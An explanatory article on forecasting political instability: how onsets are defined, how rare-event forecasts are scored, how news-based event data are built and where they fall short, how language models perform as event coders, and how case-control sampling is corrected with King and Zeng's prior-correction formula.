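# Forecasting Political Instability from Event Data: Duration Models, Case-Control Sampling and Rare Onsets

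## What counts as an onset, and how forecasts of rare events are scored

Political instability forecasting estimates, months or years ahead, the chance that a country now at peace will suffer a civil war, a coup, the forced removal of its leader or the collapse of its institutions. Political scientists have studied the causes of such events since the 1960s, and statistical work on civil war grew quickly after 2000. Most of that research tried to explain these events. Forecasting them is a separate task, because a factor can be statistically significant and still do little to identify which country will be next. Governments have funded some of the work. The Central Intelligence Agency, for example, funded the Political Instability Task Force, a group of American academics whose models recur throughout the field.

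Political instability is hard to forecast mainly because onsets are rare. An onset is the first month or year of a new episode of instability in a country that was not already in one, and the whole world sees only two or three in a typical year. Researchers use two main statistical methods to deal with this. Case-control sampling keeps every onset but only a sample of the quiet years. The split-population duration model estimates separately whether a country is at risk at all and how soon an onset would come if it is. Many researchers also use event data, which are records of who did what to whom, coded from news reports, in the hope of predicting when onsets will occur. To judge these methods, we first need to define which events they should forecast and what counts as a good score when those events are so rare.

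### The outcomes

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, cover all countries with more than half a million people and count three kinds of event:

- A civil war, ethnic or revolutionary, is a conflict involving state forces that kills at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. Its onset is the first year with 100 deaths.
- An adverse regime change is a sudden large shift away from democracy, or the collapse or radical replacement of central authority. The usual sign of the first is a fall of six or more points within three years on the Polity scale, a 21-point index of autocracy and democracy. The collapse of the Somali state, the Iranian revolution and the contested break-up of Yugoslavia also count. The negotiated division of Czechoslovakia does not, and neither does a peaceful transition to democracy.
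- A genocide or politicide is a sustained campaign by a state or its agents against a communal or political group. It nearly always follows one of the other two.

These events cluster, so Goldstone and colleagues merge any that overlap, or that fall less than five years apart in the same country, into one episode and date its onset from the first event. About half of their episodes (71 of 141) combine two or more events. To forecast "instability" in this sense is to predict that some event on the list will begin, without specifying which.

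Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, forecast irregular leadership changes, in which a leader gains or loses power in breach of the state's own rules. Because those rules differ between states, a son who inherits power from his father is a regular successor in a monarchy but could be an irregular one in a democracy. Losing an election, losing a confidence vote and dying in office all count as regular exits, while resigning under the pressure of mass protest counts as irregular.

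A coup, in which the army or another part of the state overthrows the government, is the most familiar route to such a change, but coups account for a minority of cases. Beger and colleagues compared their data with an independent list of coups and found that 16 of the 17 successful coups counted as irregular changes. The exception was Togo, where the army installed the dead president's son ahead of the lawful successor. None of the 16 failed coups counted, because the leader stayed in power. Another 29 irregular changes were not coups, so a model of coups would have no particular reason to predict them. In Romania, for example, prime minister Emil Boc resigned in 2012 amid protests against austerity. In Côte d'Ivoire, rebels deposed Laurent Gbagbo in 2011, with some French participation, after he had lost an election and refused to leave office.

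Irregular leadership changes also don't always coincide with adverse regime changes. Boc's resignation did not end Romanian democracy, and Goldstone and colleagues list an adverse regime change in Belarus for 1995 and 1996, though its president stayed in office throughout. The counting rules differ too. Mali had irregular changes in two successive months of 2012, which a five-year merging rule would count as one, and Libya's in 2011 came in the middle of a war. For irregular leadership changes, "onset" means the month in which the leader changed.

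### Onset, continuation and escalation

New violence is rare compared with ongoing violence. Between August 2024 and July 2025, 77 countries, or 40% of the total, had at least one conflict death, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), a paper on forecasting fatalities. A forecaster could correctly predict further deaths in Ukraine or Sudan during that year without understanding how wars begin.

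A test that mixes continuing wars with new ones mostly rewards predicting that wars will continue, which is easy. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, delete the later months of every conflict, which leaves only outbreaks to predict. This does not fully solve the problem. They count any month with a conflict death as conflict, so a single quiet month can separate two "outbreaks" of what most people would call the same war. In their data, almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of earlier violence. The monthly risk of a new outbreak is close to 40% just after the last one ends and about 0.2% after ten years of peace.

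They then ran a model whose three inputs were the time since the last month with any deaths, with at least 50 deaths and with at least 500. Across all outbreaks, it had an AUC of 0.92. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random onset above a random non-onset, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For countries with ten peaceful years behind them, the same model's AUC was 0.53. The time since recent violence is useful for predicting that recent wars will restart, but it says almost nothing about where a war might start after a long peace.

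*The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Bazzi, Blair and colleagues, 2022) tested forecasts of violence within Colombia and Indonesia, using two decades of detailed violence data and hundreds of annual risk factors. The models reliably identified persistent hot spots but did poorly at predicting new outbreaks and escalations.

Escalation, a rise in the intensity of violence, is a third target and can also be hard to forecast. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) simulates civil wars year by year from an initial size, and its forecasts vary so widely that a small country can end up with a larger war than a populous one. *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), reports that models using past and nearby violence did particularly well at forecasting changes in the number of conflict deaths. This is encouraging for people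 who monitor existing wars, but it is weak evidence about onsets, because a country after long peace has no recent violence of its own to put into such a model.

The targets are still connected. *Evaluating the scope and intensity of the conflict trap* (Hegre, Nygård and Ræder, 2017) describes how conflict makes its own continuation, recurrence, escalation and spread to other places more likely. An unforeseen onset therefore does harm beyond its first year, which is a large part of why researchers try to forecast the hard cases.

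### Two base rates

The base rate is the share of all observations in which an onset occurs. Two figures anchor most of what follows.

| | Goldstone and colleagues | Beger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Episode of instability | Irregular leadership change |
| Period | 1955 to 2003 | March 2001 to March 2014 |
| Unit | Country-year | Country-month |
| Observations | About 7,500 | About 26,000 |
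| Events | 141 | 45 |
| Base rate | 1.9% | 0.17% |

The elevenfold gap arises mostly because one rate is monthly and the other yearly. Regrouping Beger and colleagues' data by year raises their rate to just under 2%. The definition of the event can matter as much. Mueller and Rauh count any death after a month without one as an outbreak, which gives them 2,112 outbreaks and a rate of about 3.8% per country-month at risk, more than twenty times the rate for irregular leadership changes. Scores from studies with such different base rates are not directly comparable, even on the same measure.

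Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that turn out right, is close to useless when events are this rare. Always forecasting "no event" is 99.8% accurate on the monthly leadership data and 98.1% accurate on the yearly instability data, but it misses every event. A model built to detect events will usually score lower. At one setting, Beger and colleagues' combined model caught 22 of 44 irregular changes and raised 2,199 false alarms, which gives an accuracy of 91.4% according to the paper's table (the accompanying text gives 98.8%, which does not match the counts).

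### Warnings, hits and false alarms

Most models produce a probability for each country. To turn probabilities into warnings, the forecaster picks a cut point and flags every country above it. Three rates then describe the result:

- Recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of onsets that a warning preceded.
- The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of non-onsets that drew a warning.
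- Precision is the share of warnings that an onset followed.

Recall is the share of onsets that were preceded by a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-onsets that were, so both are conditional on the outcome. Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by an onset. It is conditional on the warning, which is all that anyone who has to act on it knows at the time.

The link between them is simple to derive. Take N observations with base rate p. There are pN onsets, and the model flags TPR of them, which gives p·TPR·N correct warnings. There are (1 − p)N non-onsets, and the model flags FPR of those, which gives (1 − p)·FPR·N false ones. Dividing the correct warnings by all warnings, N cancels:

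precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) use the same formula in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* to show that precision falls towards zero as events get rarer, unless the false-alarm rate falls too.

With a base rate of 1.9%, a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, all typical of a good yearly model, 10,000 country-years would produce the following outcome.

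| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 152 | 1,962 | 2,114 |
| No warning | 38 | 7,848 | 7,886 |
| Total | 190 | 9,810 | 10,000 |

Precision is 152 out of 2,114, or about 7%. A model that is "80% accurate" on both onsets and non-onsets gives roughly thirteen false warnings for each correct one. The Task Force's model also had a precision of about 7% when Goldstone and colleagues tested it on 1995 to 2004. The fifth of country-years with the highest estimated risk included 18 of the 21 onsets and 233 country-years that stayed stable.

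The warnings carry information even though they produce thirteen false alarms per hit. An onset follows 7.2% of the flagged country-years in the table and 0.5% of the others, so a flag marks a risk about fifteen times higher. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the cut point should depend on the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a hit, and should not be chosen to improve a statistic. By that logic, acting on the warnings in the table is better than doing nothing if catching one onset is worth more than thirteen wasted responses. It probably is if the response is adding a country to a desk officer's reading list, but almost certainly not if it is sending peacekeepers.

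With monthly data, the base rate is 0.17%, and precision drops to about 0.7% at the same recall and false-alarm rate. For half of the monthly warnings to be correct at 80% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to around 0.14%.

### Why a high AUC is compatible with mostly false warnings

Recall and precision depend on the choice of cut point, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the cut point moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen onset has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-onset.

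That definition compares one onset with one non-onset, but the yearly data contain about 52 non-onsets for each onset, and the monthly data nearly 600. If the scores in the worked example followed bell curves with equal spread for onsets and non-onsets, the model's AUC would be about 0.88, which most papers would call good. Even then, on average, 12% of non-onsets would rank above an onset, or nearly 1,200 of the 9,810 quiet country-years.

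Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUC properly measures how well a model separates events from non-events at any base rate, though no AUC value shows that a model is useful. They reject the claim that AUC misleads when events are rare, which leads some researchers to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), McDermott, Zhang and colleagues also find no general advantage for the precision-recall area when events are rare, and warn that it can favour improvements in groups where events are more frequent. The precision-recall area also depends on the base rate, so it cannot be used to compare a yearly instability model with a monthly one. It seems sensible to report AUC together with precision and recall at a stated cut point.

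### Whether the probabilities mean what they should

AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged but make the forecasts useless for planning. AUC doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely forecast probabilities match how often the events occur. In a well-calibrated model, about one in twenty of the country-years with a forecast of 5% should see an onset. A model can rank countries well and still be badly calibrated. A model that gives every country the base rate is perfectly calibrated on average, but it doesn't distinguish countries at higher risk from those at lower risk.

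The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 for an onset and 0 for none, so lower is better. Van Calster and colleagues note that it is strictly proper, so a forecaster can expect the best score only by giving the true probabilities. Accuracy lacks this property in most settings.

When onsets are rare, even an uninformative forecast can have a raw Brier score close to 0, the perfect score. A constant forecast equal to the base rate p scores p(1 − p), which is 0.019 for the yearly data and 0.0017 for the monthly data. On the data used to fit it, one simple model in Beger and colleagues' appendix has a Brier score of 0.0018, about the same as the constant forecast, and an AUC of only 0.77. The scaled Brier score accounts for the base rate. It is 1 minus the ratio of the model's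 score to that of the constant forecast, so it is 0 for a model that scores the same as the constant forecast and 1 for a perfect model.

### Few onsets, wide margins

All of these measures except the false-alarm rate depend on the number of onsets in the test, which is usually tiny. Beger and colleagues tested their model on months not used to fit it and got an AUC of 0.839. The test covered 3,764 country-months without an irregular change and 8 with one. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for that AUC is roughly 0.67 to 1, a range that includes both mediocre and perfect models. Catching one more or one fewer of the 8 onsets would change recall by 12.5 percentage points. Two models tested on those months could differ in AUC by 0.05 or even 0.1 by chance.

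Goldstone and colleagues' ten-year test is more reliable, but 18 hits out of 21 is still compatible with a true recall between about 64% and 97%. Mueller and Rauh's published margins are also wider when there are fewer outbreaks to count. Their history model scores 0.91 to 0.93 on all outbreaks, and 0.44 to 0.63 on the far fewer outbreaks that follow ten years of peace.

Calibration is even harder to check. If a model gives 1,000 country-months a risk of 0.2% each, the expected number of onsets is two, but zero or four would not be very surprising even if the model were well calibrated. Finer data do not help much, because splitting years into months produces twelve times as many observations but no more coups, wars or fallen leaders.

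## How news reports become event data, and what the data miss

Monthly observations help only if the predictors change from month to month, and most traits that distinguish stable countries from unstable ones barely do. In Beger and colleagues' data, average income varies widely between countries, with a mean of $10,684 and a standard deviation of $15,400, but within a country it typically grows by about 2% a year, give or take six percentage points. Income can help to show that Mali is at more risk of a coup than Sweden, but it can't single out March 2012, when Mali's army took power. Researchers mostly use news reports to forecast timing.

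### From a sentence to a monthly count

Suppose a news agency publishes this invented sentence: "Opposition supporters marched on the interior ministry in Bamako on Tuesday to demand the president's resignation." A human or machine coder would turn it into a record like this one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source actor | Opposition supporters (Malian dissidents) |
| Target actor | Interior ministry (Malian government) |
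| Action | 1411, demonstrate for a change of leader |
| Root code | 14, protest |
| Group | Material conflict |
| Place | Bamako, Mali |
| Date | The Tuesday of the march |

The action code comes from the Conflict and Mediation Event Observations (CAMEO) codebook. It has 20 root codes, from 01 for public statements to 20 for unconventional mass violence, and more than 200 categories. *Generating Politically-Relevant Event Data* (2016) explains that a list of verb phrases defines each category. Traditional coding software searches the text for those phrases, which is fast but error-prone. For example, the Bamako sentence also contains the word "demand", which has its own root code, so a program that matched that word would record a verbal demand and miss the march.

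Researchers often collapse the root codes into four groups: verbal cooperation (statements, appeals and talks), material cooperation (aid and concessions), verbal conflict (demands, criticism and threats) and material conflict (protests, coercion, assaults and fighting).

Small differences in wording can move an event from one group to another. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Algerian activist's hunger strike against abuses by the security forces. The correct code is "threat" (verbal conflict) for announcing the strike, "protest" for carrying it out, and "yield" (material cooperation) for ending it after negotiations. These labels belong to PLOVER, a newer codebook that, according to *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026), replaces CAMEO's hundreds of categories with 18 broad event types.

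In the last step, Beger and colleagues count the records in each group for each country and month, keeping only those in which both actors and the event are in the same country. The Bamako march adds one to Mali's count of material conflict by dissidents against the government. A march of 200 people and a march of 200,000 would each add one, although the larger march will usually generate more reports.

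### The main collections

People compiled the first event data by reading newspapers. In the World Event/Interaction Survey, which the political scientist Charles McClelland began in the 1960s, students and naval cadets were among those who coded the *New York Times* (Schrodt 2023). Today, some collections rely mainly on machines and others mainly on people.

| Collection | Coder | Events covered | New data |
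|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS | Machine | Cooperation and conflict of all kinds, from 1991 | None since April 2023 |
| POLECAT | Machine | Cooperation and conflict of all kinds, from 2018 | Nominally weekly; current status uncertain |
| GDELT | Machine | Cooperation and conflict of all kinds | Weekly or faster |
| ACLED | People | Political violence and protest; Africa from 1997, other regions later | Weekly |
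| UCDP | People | Organised violence in armed conflicts | Monthly, preliminary |

The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) began as a forecasting project for the American defence and intelligence community, and Beger and colleagues drew their event predictors from it. Lockheed Martin, its main contractor, reported that the collection held over 25 million events from 45 million stories in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, with an accuracy above 80%. This self-reported figure describes how accurately the stories were coded, not how completely they cover the world.

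The Political Instability Task Force sponsored a successor, POLECAT. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (2023) describes POLECAT's coding system, which uses machine learning instead of hand-built phrase lists. The system processes news in seven languages from more than a thousand sources, according to the *POLECAT Documentation*. Many of the resulting records are incomplete. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* started with 2.23 million POLECAT records and had about 556,000 left after dropping those that named no actor, or named one actor but no recipient. A count of protests against the government would miss a protest "against corruption" with no stated target.

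The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) employs about 200 regional experts, who use local and national media and reports from non-governmental organisations. Their work goes through several rounds of review. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) also uses human coders. *Mapping the long-term trajectories of political violence in Africa* (2026) notes that UCDP's event dataset records only organised violence within armed conflicts, whereas ACLED also includes riots and protests. UCDP is therefore better suited to defining the outbreak of a war than to detecting the unrest that might precede one. ACLED can do both, but its data cover a short period. *The Dispossessed* (2026) describes even its African coverage as sparse before 2002, which leaves few onsets from which to estimate a model.

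ACLED and UCDP are the safest choices for current data in late 2026. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) describes weekly releases from ACLED and monthly updates from UCDP. It also lists the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone (GDELT) and "ICEWS/POLECAT" among the sources with weekly updates, but ICEWS had closed three years earlier, so the list is weak evidence that the machine-coded collections are still updated. *The Dispossessed* uses GDELT article data up to 2025. The POLECAT records in *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* stop in July 2024, and it is unclear whether POLECAT's weekly postings continue.

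### Turning counts into predictors

Researchers rarely put raw counts straight into a model. Beger and colleagues first split them by direction, counting separately what dissidents do to the government, what the government does to dissidents, and what parts of the government do to each other. Direction matters because a rise in hostile statements between ministers and generals may point to a coup, while a rise in arrests of protesters may show that the government is still firmly in control.

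The counts are also lagged by a month, so the model pairs an outcome in April with events in March. Without the lag, protests that follow a coup could help "predict" it.

The next step is to take a logarithm, because event counts are extremely uneven. Huang and Hampton (2025), in *Forecasting Geopolitical Events with a Sparse Temporal Fusion Transformer and Gaussian Process*, compiled weekly GDELT counts for 97 provinces in five Middle Eastern countries, with a separate series for each CAMEO root code. Zeros made up 92.7% of the entries. Among the rest, the median was 3, but the top 1% exceeded 120. Without the logarithm, a few violent weeks would dominate any estimate. Beger and colleagues use log₁₀(count + 1), adding 1 because zero has no logarithm. Counts of 0, 9 and 99 become 0, 1 and 2, so a rise from 9 events to 99 has the same weight as a rise from 0 to 9.

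A spatial lag measures what is happening nearby. If Mali's four nearest neighbours had 40, 12, 8 and 0 protests last month, Mali's spatial lag for protests is their average, 15. Beger and colleagues also try averages over all countries, with more weight on closer ones, and averages in which "near" means similar in political regime, economy or recent events. Averages based on similarity allow for the possibility that protesters in one autocracy could follow the example of a similar country far away.

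To check which predictors could help with timing, Beger and colleagues split each one's variation in two. Write x for the value in country c and month t, x̄ for the overall mean and x̄_c for the country's own mean. Then, summing over all country-months:

Σ(x − x̄)² = Σ(x̄_c − x̄)² + Σ(x − x̄_c)²

The first term on the right is variation between countries, and the second is variation within them over time. Income varies mostly between countries, while counts of protests or fighting vary mostly within them over time. Predicting timing requires variation over time, but that variation isn't sufficient, because some of it comes from changes in news coverage rather than in events.

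### Duplicates, news volume and uneven coverage

A person who reads five reports of the Bamako march will normally record one march, but a machine may record five. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that GDELT also produces several rows for a single news event, one for each pair of actors and one for each event code. That paper counts distinct web addresses instead of rows. This removes the repeated rows, but the resulting count of articles measures press attention more than events.

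Some records describe events that never happened. In work cited by Razakason and colleagues, Fritz and others treat the recorded events of the Syrian civil war as a mixture of real and spurious ones, and find that ignoring the spurious ones can bias a model's estimates.

The volume of news has also changed over time. ICEWS has 18.5 million events for 1991 to 2013, of which 16 million date from 2001 or later. Beger and colleagues attribute a sharp break in 1996 to a probable technical change in the source of the stories, and the rapid growth after it to the spread of online news. The ICEWS team managed to correct for this growth from 2001 on, which is why Beger and colleagues' data start in that year. GDELT's counts rise with the number of stories, so researchers have to rescale them before comparing one decade with another. A model fitted to the raw counts could show unrest growing when only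 the number of stories had grown.

Coverage differs even more between countries. For 2001 to 2013, Beger and colleagues found fewer than 300 ICEWS events per million people in Cameroon and Madagascar, about 500 in China and more than 40,000 in Israel and Lebanon. They take this as a sign of bias, assuming that events should be roughly proportional to population. That assumption is too strong, since Israel and Lebanon were at war in 2006 and Madagascar was not, but a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain by real events alone. Uneven coverage matters for forecasting because irregular leadership changes are most common where coverage seems thinnest. If protests do precede the fall of leaders, heavy reporting of harmless protests in Europe could hide the pattern. Beger and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing event counts by each country's total, without success.

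Razakason and colleagues review other studies that compared news-based data with independent records. In Guatemala, Davenport and Ball compared newspaper reports of state violence from 1977 to 1995 with records from human rights groups and interviews with witnesses. The newspapers concentrated on the cities, the human rights groups on incidents with many deaths, and the interviews on the countryside. In Afghanistan, Weidmann checked UCDP's events against the military's incident reports. The news-based locations were reasonably accurate at the district level but much less so at the village level, and the casualty figures were fairly accurate.

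Location errors of a few miles hardly matter to a forecaster who counts events by country, but missing events do. Croicu and Eck found that events without deaths are much more likely to go unreported. These events matter most for early warning, because the period before an onset is by definition not yet a war. Missing deaths can also distort the outcome being forecast. Mueller and Rauh count renewed violence as a new outbreak after a single quiet month, so one unreported death can create a false outbreak in the middle of a war.

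Researchers disagree about how much reporting bias distorts findings. Pierskalla and Hollenbach found more violence in parts of Africa with mobile phone coverage and argued that phones help fighters coordinate. Weidmann replied that phones may just help journalists hear about violence. Hollenbach and Pierskalla then showed that the relationship also held for deadlier events, which are harder to miss, and when they assumed that up to a quarter of events in areas without coverage had gone unrecorded. The dispute matters less for forecasting, because a predictor that works only because of reporting bias still predicts recorded events until the phone network expands.

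### Late and revised entries

Even events that reach a database may arrive too late for a forecast. To measure the delay, Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and noted when each African event first appeared. They needed their own copies because ACLED's date stamp changes whenever somebody edits a record. They excluded places with almost no recorded conflict and large batches of old events, such as 3,901 from South Sudan that a single source supplied on one day. About 52,800 events in 50 countries remained.

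For the week beginning 17 June 2024, ACLED listed 445 events on 30 June and 870 by late December, so just over half had appeared within two weeks. Before the old batches were removed, about 84% of events had appeared within 20 weeks and 90% within 100 weeks.

Razakason and colleagues then estimated the chance that an event not yet reported would appear in a given week. Once they allowed for differences between countries, protests appeared fastest, and battles and attacks on civilians slowest. Deadlier events appeared sooner. Compared with closed autocracies, the weekly rate of reporting was about 19% higher in democracies and about 19% lower in autocracies that hold elections. Reporting was faster where governments censored less, but slower where journalists censored themselves less. Razakason and colleagues suggest that self-censorship may keep some events out of the news altogether, so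 those events are never recorded as late.

These delays can make a past forecast look better than it could have been at the time. A researcher testing in December 2024 whether a model would have foreseen a crisis in July would find 870 events for the week of 17 June, but a forecaster on 30 June had only 445. On the logarithmic scale, the predictor would have been 2.65 instead of 2.94. The forecaster would also have compared a half-complete week with nearly complete earlier ones, so violence could have seemed to be falling when it was steady or rising.

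The revisions might depend on the outcome. If a war or coup draws reporters and investigators to a country, they may uncover earlier incidents, and the data for the months before the onset will then contain warning signs that nobody had seen at the time. Razakason and colleagues don't test for this or measure how much revised data change forecast scores. They stress that the delays hardly affect research on events from long ago, once the entries are complete. The delays become a problem when researchers present a test on complete data as evidence of how well a model would have worked in real time.

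The remedy for late reporting is to save dated copies of the data and test each forecast on the copy that existed when the forecast was due. Leaving a month or more between the events and the forecast also helps, but the forecast then relies on older information. Nowcasting instead scales up recent counts to allow for reports still to come. If 51% of events usually appear within a week, 445 reported events imply a total of about 870. But the right correction varies by country. In Sudan many events appeared within five weeks, while in Cameroon reporting tended to peak around week 13. A single factor for all of Africa would raise Sudan's recent counts too much and Cameroon's too little.

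### Language models as coders

Human coding is slow and costly, so researchers have begun to test whether large language models can do it. *LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from ACLED data, with 39,786 events in 20 languages. It scores models by F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure out of 100. Given only instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 79.6 at choosing among 25 event types. The best model trained on ACLED's own coding scored 87.5.

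Identifying the actors was harder. GPT-4o scored 45.7 on this task, against 82.7 for the best trained model, and 58.3 on the whole record, against 78.4. The trained models lost their advantage on actors absent from their training data, where none of them scored above 12.6 and the best system of any kind scored 30.4. This is a serious weakness for forecasting onsets, because a new rebellion may well involve a group that no database has listed before.

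He and colleagues tested whether four small open models follow the codebook by asking them to sort 1,033 examples into 15 PLOVER event types. Given only the names of the types, the models had an average F1 of 0.457 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as an older phrase-matching program (0.463). Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases to the codebook raised the average to 0.633, but a specialised system with hand-written rules scored 0.824. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in the fuller codebook, 21.2% of the answers changed. Overall accuracy stayed almost the same, so a forecaster who checked only accuracy would not notice the changes. Coarser categories are safer, since the average score with the fuller codebook was 0.808 for the four groups of verbal and material cooperation and conflict.

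The errors can also run mostly in one direction. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested four small open models on sorting events from Nigeria and Cameroon into ACLED's six main types, and their accuracy ranged from 62% to 79%. Google's Gemma labelled up to 18% of battles as violence against civilians but never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. In Cameroon, adding loaded phrases to the descriptions changed up to two-thirds of some models' answers. Such phrases almost never changed the answers of two models that the study trained on African ACLED data. Those models were 94% to 97% accurate, though their classifications were still more lenient towards state forces than towards other armed groups. All the models were given ACLED's own short summaries, which are probably easier to classify than raw news.

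Most of these models are small, and all are old by the standards of late 2026. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, included stronger ones, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and coded them themselves, using the same instructions they gave to 13 models. Apart from one older model, the models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other, and disagreements tended to occur on the same texts. Clearer instructions increased agreement among both humans and models. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about political texts in general, so they did not require a model to identify actors, dates and duplicate reports. But the results suggest that the low scores of small models are weak evidence of what the best current models could do with a good codebook.

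Better coding would not recover events that the press never reported, but it could make it practical to recode decades of old news with one model and one set of rules. Forecasters would need to do that before switching coders, because a switch partway through a series could produce a jump in the counts that could be mistaken for a real change in events.

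## Why researchers sample cases and controls, and how to recover true risk

Measuring predictors takes a lot of work, whether people or machines do the coding. A team that adds a variable to the yearly data of Goldstone and colleagues has to code about 7,500 country-years, 98% of which contain no onset.

Case-control sampling avoids most of this work, because researchers collect predictors only for the onsets (the cases) and a random sample of the quiet years (the controls). But a model fitted to such a sample produces probabilities far above the true risk, so researchers have to correct them.

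### Why onsets carry most of the information

As an invented example, we might have 10,000 country-years with 190 onsets and want to know whether a war in a neighbouring country raises the risk of onset.

| | Onset | No onset | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| War next door | 95 | 1,962 | 4.6% |
| No war next door | 95 | 7,848 | 1.2% |

The odds of an onset are the number of country-years with one divided by the number without. They are 95/1,962 next to a war and 95/7,848 elsewhere, so the odds ratio is 4. By a standard formula, the standard error of its logarithm, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, is

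√(1/95 + 1/95 + 1/1,962 + 1/7,848) = 0.147

The two onset cells contribute 97% of the sum under the square root. Adding another 9,810 quiet country-years in the same proportions would lower the standard error only to 0.146, whereas adding another 190 onsets would lower it to 0.106. For the same reason, leaving out most of the quiet years raises the standard error only modestly.

| Controls per onset | Country-years to code | Standard error | Increase over full data |
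|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 0.232 | 58% |
| 3 | 760 | 0.179 | 21% |
| 5 | 1,140 | 0.166 | 13% |
| 10 | 2,090 | 0.156 | 6% |
| All (about 52) | 10,000 | 0.147 | none |

Sampling three controls per onset cuts the coding by 92% and widens the margin of error by about a fifth. A team may well gain more than it loses if it spends the saved time measuring its predictors better.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, make the argument for models with several predictors. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, sets the logarithm of the odds equal to a constant plus a weighted sum of the predictors:

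ln[π/(1 − π)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

An observation with onset probability π adds to the precision of the coefficients in proportion to π(1 − π), which is largest at π = 0.5. Other things equal, a country-year with a 5% risk adds nearly ten times as much as one with a 0.5% risk. If the model has any explanatory power, its estimated risk is usually higher for country-years with an onset than for those without one, so an extra onset adds more precision than an extra year without one.

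Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved a stronger result for very rare events. As the data grow, standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of events, not the number of observations. Discarding controls loses no precision in the limit if those kept far outnumber the events, but loses some if the numbers are similar. Copying the onsets to balance the data, another common practice, can also make the estimates less precise. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends the main result to models in which the log-odds need not be a weighted sum of the predictors. Wang's proof assumes independent observations, which successive years in one country are not, so country-year data probably contain even less information than this result implies.

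King and Zeng advise researchers to keep every onset and usually no more than two to five times as many controls. A researcher can start with one control per onset and add more until the confidence intervals are narrow enough. One of their data sets has 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, 1,042 of them for pairs at war. Keeping every war and five controls for each would leave 6,252 records, about 2% of the total. Their companion article, *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations* (2001), treats wasteful data collection as a more important problem than any flaw in the statistics. Scholars who feared having too few wars to study had built huge data sets with few predictors, most of them poorly measured.

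Case-control sampling fails if the cases and controls come from different populations. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The two groups would also differ in how readily they seek medical care, so the comparison would confuse the causes of cancer with the causes of diagnosis. Political scientists can avoid this problem more easily because they usually have a full list of onsets and can draw controls from a full list of countries, but taking controls only from countries with good statistics would recreate it.

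### What sampling does to odds and probabilities

Now draw three controls per onset from the invented data, and suppose that the 570 controls mirror the quiet years exactly.

| | Onset | Control | Share with an onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| War next door | 95 | 114 | 45.5% |
| No war next door | 95 | 456 | 17.2% |

The odds ratio is still (95/114)/(95/456) = 4. Sampling multiplies both control cells by the same fraction, 570/9,810. This fraction cancels in the odds ratio but not in the probabilities, which are now about ten and fourteen times too high. The relative risk, which is the ratio of the two probabilities, falls from 3.9 to 2.6.

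In the full data, the odds ratio of 4 is close to the relative risk of 3.9, because onsets are rare in both groups. A researcher who only wants to know how much a neighbouring war multiplies the risk could therefore use the odds ratio, but a forecaster needs the risk itself.

A random sample of controls inflates precision but leaves recall, the false-alarm rate and AUC unchanged, apart from chance variation. The yearly model with 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate had a precision of about 7% in the full data, but would have a precision of 57% in a sample with three controls per onset.

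### Prior correction

Let s be the share of non-onsets that enter the sample. Since every onset enters it, for any values of the predictors

sample odds = true odds / s

After taking logarithms, the only difference between the two is a constant, −ln(s). The sample therefore gives the right coefficients for the predictors, apart from chance, and a β₀ that is too high. Prior correction subtracts the excess. With τ for the share of onsets in the population and ȳ for their share in the sample, King and Zeng's formula is

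corrected β₀ = estimated β₀ − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) · (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

The product in square brackets equals 1/s, the number of non-onsets in the population for each one in the sample. With three controls per onset, ȳ is 25%, and with Goldstone and colleagues' base rate, τ is 1.9%. The amount to subtract is

ln[(0.981/0.019) · (0.25/0.75)] = ln(17.2) ≈ 2.85

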